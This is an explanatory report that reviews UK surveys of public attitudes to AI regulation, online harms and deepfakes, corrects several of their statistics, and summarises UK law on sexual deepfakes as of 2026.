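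Support for regulation therefore doesn't disappear when people hear about a drawback. People's tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out can't explain the gap between the two figures, because it would have raised both. Still, "slows things down" is a vague drawback, and few people would say they want unsafe products. At least 27% must have agreed with both statements, although a government might have to choose between them.

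Organisations with different aims have also found public backing for their proposals. ControlAI campaigns for limits on powerful AI, and its *2025 Poll Results* reports that 74% in a YouGov poll supported making the government's AI safety institute a regulator. *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the Tony Blair Institute used an Ipsos poll of 3,727 adults to argue for strengthening existing regulators instead of passing a single large AI bill. In that poll, 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy.

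People who agree that the public is worried about AI can still disagree about whether a new law is needed. In the press release for the 2025 survey, Margetts stressed funding for regulators, while Field Reid criticised the government for not legislating. Margetts contributed to the survey and also co-wrote the Blair Institute's report.

### Where UK law stands

As of December 2026, the UK has no general AI law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but in December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill".

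The government has since looked for narrower powers. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services from emerging threats (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Within days, according to Smith's critical comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), ministers had proposed a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers resemble some of those in the 2025 survey, which asked about monitoring risks and getting safety information from developers.

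The UK government is still not prioritising a dedicated AI law. It first wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree common safeguards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has gone further and rejected a UK law, telling the BBC that one could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

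The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 poll included a question about a similar trade-off. Fewer than a quarter of respondents disagreed that the government should prioritise UK AI companies, even if that meant not using more powerful products from abroad. But people who would give up a more powerful foreign product to help British firms might not do so for the sake of regulation.

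## Surveys of online harms, safety measures and deepfakes

Respondents to the 2023 survey on AI also answered three questions about harmful material online. Enock led this part of the work with Pica Johansson, Jonathan Bright and Helen Margetts. *Tracking experiences of online harms and attitudes towards online safety interventions* (Enock, Johansson and colleagues, 2023) reported the answers of 4,012 people in March 2023, three months before the rest of the survey's results came out. The sample is better than those of Enock's later surveys on online safety because it came from Kantar's random probability panel, while the later surveys used Prolific.

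### Harmful content and what people wanted done about it

The team first told respondents that some people worry about harmful content on platforms such as Twitter and Facebook, and gave examples including hate speech, false information, bullying and the promotion of self-harm. It then asked how often they had witnessed content they considered harmful, and how often they had received such content meant for them personally.

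Of the respondents, 66% had witnessed harmful content and 29% had received it directly. Among 25–34-year-olds, 87% had witnessed it, compared with 47% of 65–74-year-olds and 27% of people aged 75 and over. Younger people spend more time online and have more social media accounts, which the team thinks may explain part of the difference.

Respondents decided for themselves what counted as harmful, so someone who had seen a rude joke and someone who had seen a video of a suicide could give the same answer. The question also set no time limit. Ofcom had found in 2022 that 62% of internet users had come across potentially harmful content in a four-week period. If both surveys had counted the same things, the share who had ever seen harmful content should have been much higher than 66%.

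The report is also unclear about how many people often saw such content. It gives 23% for "many times", in one place as a share of people who had witnessed harmful content and in another as a share of everyone. If the first is correct, the figure would be 15% of the public.

The team then listed actions that platforms and the government could take. Of the respondents, 79% wanted platforms to ban or suspend users who create harmful content, and 73% wanted platforms to remove the content. For the government, 72% chose large fines for platforms that fail to deal with it, and 66% chose legal proceedings. Conservative and Labour voters gave similar answers, but age groups differed. Among 65–74-year-olds, 88% supported bans, compared with 69% of 18–24-year-olds, although the younger group had seen far more harmful content. Young people may get used to it, or older people may have been imagining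 something worse.

As with the survey's question about AI regulation, none of the options mentioned a drawback. People also had their own ideas of what was harmful, so the 73% who agreed that platforms should remove harmful content may have disagreed about which posts to remove.

Stevens, Enock and colleagues (2024) gave 1,992 people definitions of 15 specific harms in *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*, an early version of *Gendered Inequalities in Online Harms*. Men and women had seen harmful content to a roughly similar extent, but 23% of women were comfortable expressing political opinions online, compared with 40% of men.

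In *How do people protect themselves against online misinformation?*, Enock, Bright and colleagues (2024) found that worry about misinformation rarely led people to seek training. Of their 1,993 respondents, 86% were concerned about misinformation on social media, but only 3% had taken a media literacy course. Among those who had not taken one and did not plan to, 51% thought they wouldn't learn much. Slightly more people (5%) had played a game that teaches players to recognise misleading tactics. Among the reasons players wrote in themselves, the most common was taking part in another study on Prolific, so the share of the public who have played such a game is probably lower.

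### The deepfake survey

Tvesha Sippy, Enock, Bright and Margetts surveyed 1,403 UK adults for *Behind the Deepfake* between 31 May and 5 June 2024, a month before a general election. They recruited respondents through Prolific, and 83% had already heard the word "deepfake". The team asked respondents which of six types of deepfake they had personally encountered.

| Type of deepfake | Had encountered it |
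|---|---|
| Actors, musicians, influencers and other entertainers | 50.2% |
| Videos made for entertainment or education | 49.3% |
| Politicians | 34.1% |
| Sexual images or videos made without consent | 18.8% |
| Others the respondent thought potentially harmful, such as health misinformation | 15.8% |
| Impersonations of someone the respondent knows, for fraud | 9.0% |

The types overlap. A fake sexual video of an actor, for example, belongs in at least two rows.

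Far more people were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes (90.4%) than had encountered the harmful types. Most (66.1%) weren't sure whether they could spot a deepfake, and only 17.4% thought they could. A large majority (87.3%) wanted platforms to ban or suspend users who distribute potentially harmful deepfakes.

Another 8.1% said they had made a deepfake themselves. This includes anyone who had used an app to put a friend's face on a film character, so it doesn't show how many people make harmful ones.

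### What the 15%, 5.7% and 127.4% mean

*Behind the Deepfake* reports in its abstract that "on average, 15% of people report exposure to harmful deepfakes". This is the average of three rows in the table: (18.8 + 9.0 + 15.8) ÷ 3 = 14.5. The share of people who had encountered at least one harmful deepfake must be higher, though readers could easily mistake the 15% for that share.

The share of people who had encountered at least one of the three types of deepfake can't be below 18.8%, the share who had encountered sexual deepfakes. It would be 43.6% if nobody had encountered more than one type, and about 38% if encountering one type made no difference to the chance of encountering another. But people who spend a lot of time online probably encounter several types, so the true share is probably between 19% and 38%. The team could calculate it exactly from the individual answers.

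The 5.7% comes from a more careful method, which used placebo items to try to correct for the fact that people sometimes say they remember things they never saw. The team described six political deepfakes that had actually circulated, such as a recording of Keir Starmer swearing at staff, and five that it had made up, such as a recording of Starmer admitting to past cannabis use. On average, 9.1% of respondents said they had come across each real deepfake and 3.5% said the same of each invented one. The difference is the estimate of true recall. The rounded figures give 5.6%, and the paper's 5.7% presumably comes from subtracting before rounding.

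The subtraction assumes that people wrongly claim to remember real deepfakes as often as invented ones, which may not be true because the real ones had been in the news. The BBC reported on a fake recording of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, so some respondents may have recognised the story without having heard the recording. If so, 5.7% overestimates how many people came across each deepfake. But some people will have seen or heard one and forgotten it, which would make the estimate too low.

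The 5.7% is also an average across the six deepfakes. The share who had come across at least one could be as high as 34%, if nobody remembered more than one.

The team didn't use placebo items for the broader types in the table. If 3.5% of people would also wrongly say they had seen a fraudulent impersonation, more than a third of the 9% who reported seeing one would be misremembering.

The paper also reports that women were 127.4% more likely than men to be afraid of becoming a target of deepfake pornography. But its table shows that 33.2% of women and 18.2% of men were afraid, which makes women 82% more likely (33.2 ÷ 18.2 = 1.82).

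The larger number seems to be a change in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of being afraid were 33.2 ÷ 66.8, or 0.50, for women and 18.2 ÷ 81.8, or 0.22, for men, so the odds for women were about 123% higher. The small difference from 127.4% may arise because the team's regression also accounted for age.

| Fear of becoming a target of | Men | Women | "More likely" in the paper | Increase in odds | Increase in probability |
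|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake pornography | 18.2% | 33.2% | 127.4% | 123% | 82% |
| Deepfake fraud | 53.8% | 67.2% | 77.9% | 76% | 25% |
| Other harmful deepfakes | 45.3% | 54.8% | 47.7% | 46% | 21% |

Odds and probabilities are almost the same for rare events but differ more as events become more common, so the exaggeration is worst for fraud, which most people feared. Stevens and colleagues describe their results in the same way. They write that women were 489% more likely than men to fear receiving misogyny, but the shares were 48.5% and 13.8%, which makes women 251% more likely. Women were more afraid in both studies, but by less than the wording suggests.

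### How far the sample affects the results

In the deepfake survey, 55.7% of respondents had degrees, compared with 35.1% of the weighted sample in the 2023 survey. Prolific matched the deepfake survey's sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity, but not education.

The sample's high share of graduates can't have had much effect on the main result. In the most extreme case, every graduate in the sample was concerned about deepfakes, and 78% of the others must have been concerned to produce the overall 90.4%. Reducing the share of graduates to 35.1% would then lower the total only to about 86%.

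Exposure is more of a problem, because Prolific's members probably spend more time online than average and have more chances to meet deepfakes.

The 2025 survey used a random probability panel that included people who don't use the internet, and 94% of respondents were concerned about the spread of harmful AI-generated content. The questions weren't the same as in the Prolific surveys, but the high level of concern doesn't depend on recruiting people through Prolific.

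### Why a later survey found more exposure

In the same 2025 survey, 58% of people said they had come across deepfakes. That figure covers deepfakes of any kind, while the 15% is an average for three harmful types, so the gap between them doesn't show a huge increase. A fairer comparison is with the share of people in 2024 who had come across at least one of the six types, which must have been at least 50.2%.

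Some of the remaining difference could be a real increase. The second survey's fieldwork took place about five months later, around the time of a US presidential election. The change of panel is unlikely to explain that difference, since Prolific's members should have come across more deepfakes than the public.

The wording matters even more for fraud. In the later survey, 58% of respondents had encountered financial fraud or scams, compared with 9% in the deepfake survey. The deepfake survey asked only about AI impersonations of someone the respondent knew, while the later one asked about online harms that "may have been" AI-generated, so people could include ordinary scams. For each of the four harms, at least 20% of respondents weren't sure whether AI was involved. The survey report's summary describes the results as "high exposure to AI-generated harms", which these answers don't establish.

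Crest Advisory, a crime and justice consultancy, later surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser published the results in November 2025 in *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*. 67% had seen a deepfake or thought they might have. People most often described the content as humorous (43%), related to scams (43%) or political (42%), and 21% said they had viewed a sexual deepfake. The 67% includes people who were unsure, so it doesn't show that exposure has grown since 2024.

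### Whether people worry too much

Nine in ten people are concerned about deepfakes and far fewer have encountered a harmful one, so the public may be overreacting. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 papers, offers some support for this. The reviewers found no conclusive evidence that deepfakes are unusually persuasive, partly because many experiments didn't compare them with other false content, such as text. They conclude that "scare mongering" has far outpaced research on the harms.

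This is a good reason to doubt some fears about elections, which concerned 87.4% of people in the deepfake survey. It has much less bearing on sexual deepfakes, because a fake nude can humiliate the person in it even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

Low reported exposure to deepfakes is also a poor guide to the danger they pose. The survey asked whether people had encountered deepfakes, not whether they had been depicted in one. Men reported more exposure than women to sexual deepfakes, but women were more afraid of becoming targets. Their fear is reasonable, because the people who watch such videos are often not the people shown in them. *Behind the Deepfake* cites 2019 research which found that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography, mostly targeting women. People who are fooled by a deepfake also won't report having seen one, so surveys are least likely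 to pick up the most convincing fakes.

People can also reasonably worry about things that will probably never happen to them. The most common concern was that deepfakes would add to child sexual abuse material (94.3%), which people can worry about without having seen any. The survey asked only how afraid people were, so it can't show whether they overestimate the danger to themselves. To find that out, researchers would have to ask how likely people think they are to become targets and compare the answers with how often it happens.

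About 70% of respondents at least somewhat trusted that online images, video and audio were genuine, which suggests that most people aren't panicking. The authors take this as a sign that people may need to be more sceptical, but trusting what they see online "somewhat" seems sensible if most of it is genuine.

### The law on sexual deepfakes

*Behind the Deepfake* says the government had recently made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes, through an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill. But the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Creating such an image of an adult without consent became an offence only on 6 February 2026, the date set by *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the government brought forward its announcement after people used the chatbot Grok to make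 sexualised images of others. Asking for such an image is also an offence, even if nobody makes it, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026).

The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says it bans making or supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people, and lets courts order offenders to delete images. The Act also requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) described this duty as already binding in April, but the Act's provisions take effect at different times, and in August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked some as not in force.

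A removal deadline that starts when content is reported helps only people who can report it. In International Business Times UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*, the lawyer Hanna Basha says that many victims can't find where to report abusive content. In the deepfake survey, 82.4% had wanted platforms to make reporting and removal requests easier. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

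These changes cover only part of what people wanted in 2024, when 72.1% chose strict laws against making and distributing harmful deepfakes of any kind. Using a deepfake to defraud someone was already illegal as fraud. For political deepfakes, Enock and her co-authors pointed to existing laws on online safety and elections, but cited campaigners who said regulators needed clearer guidance on enforcing them.
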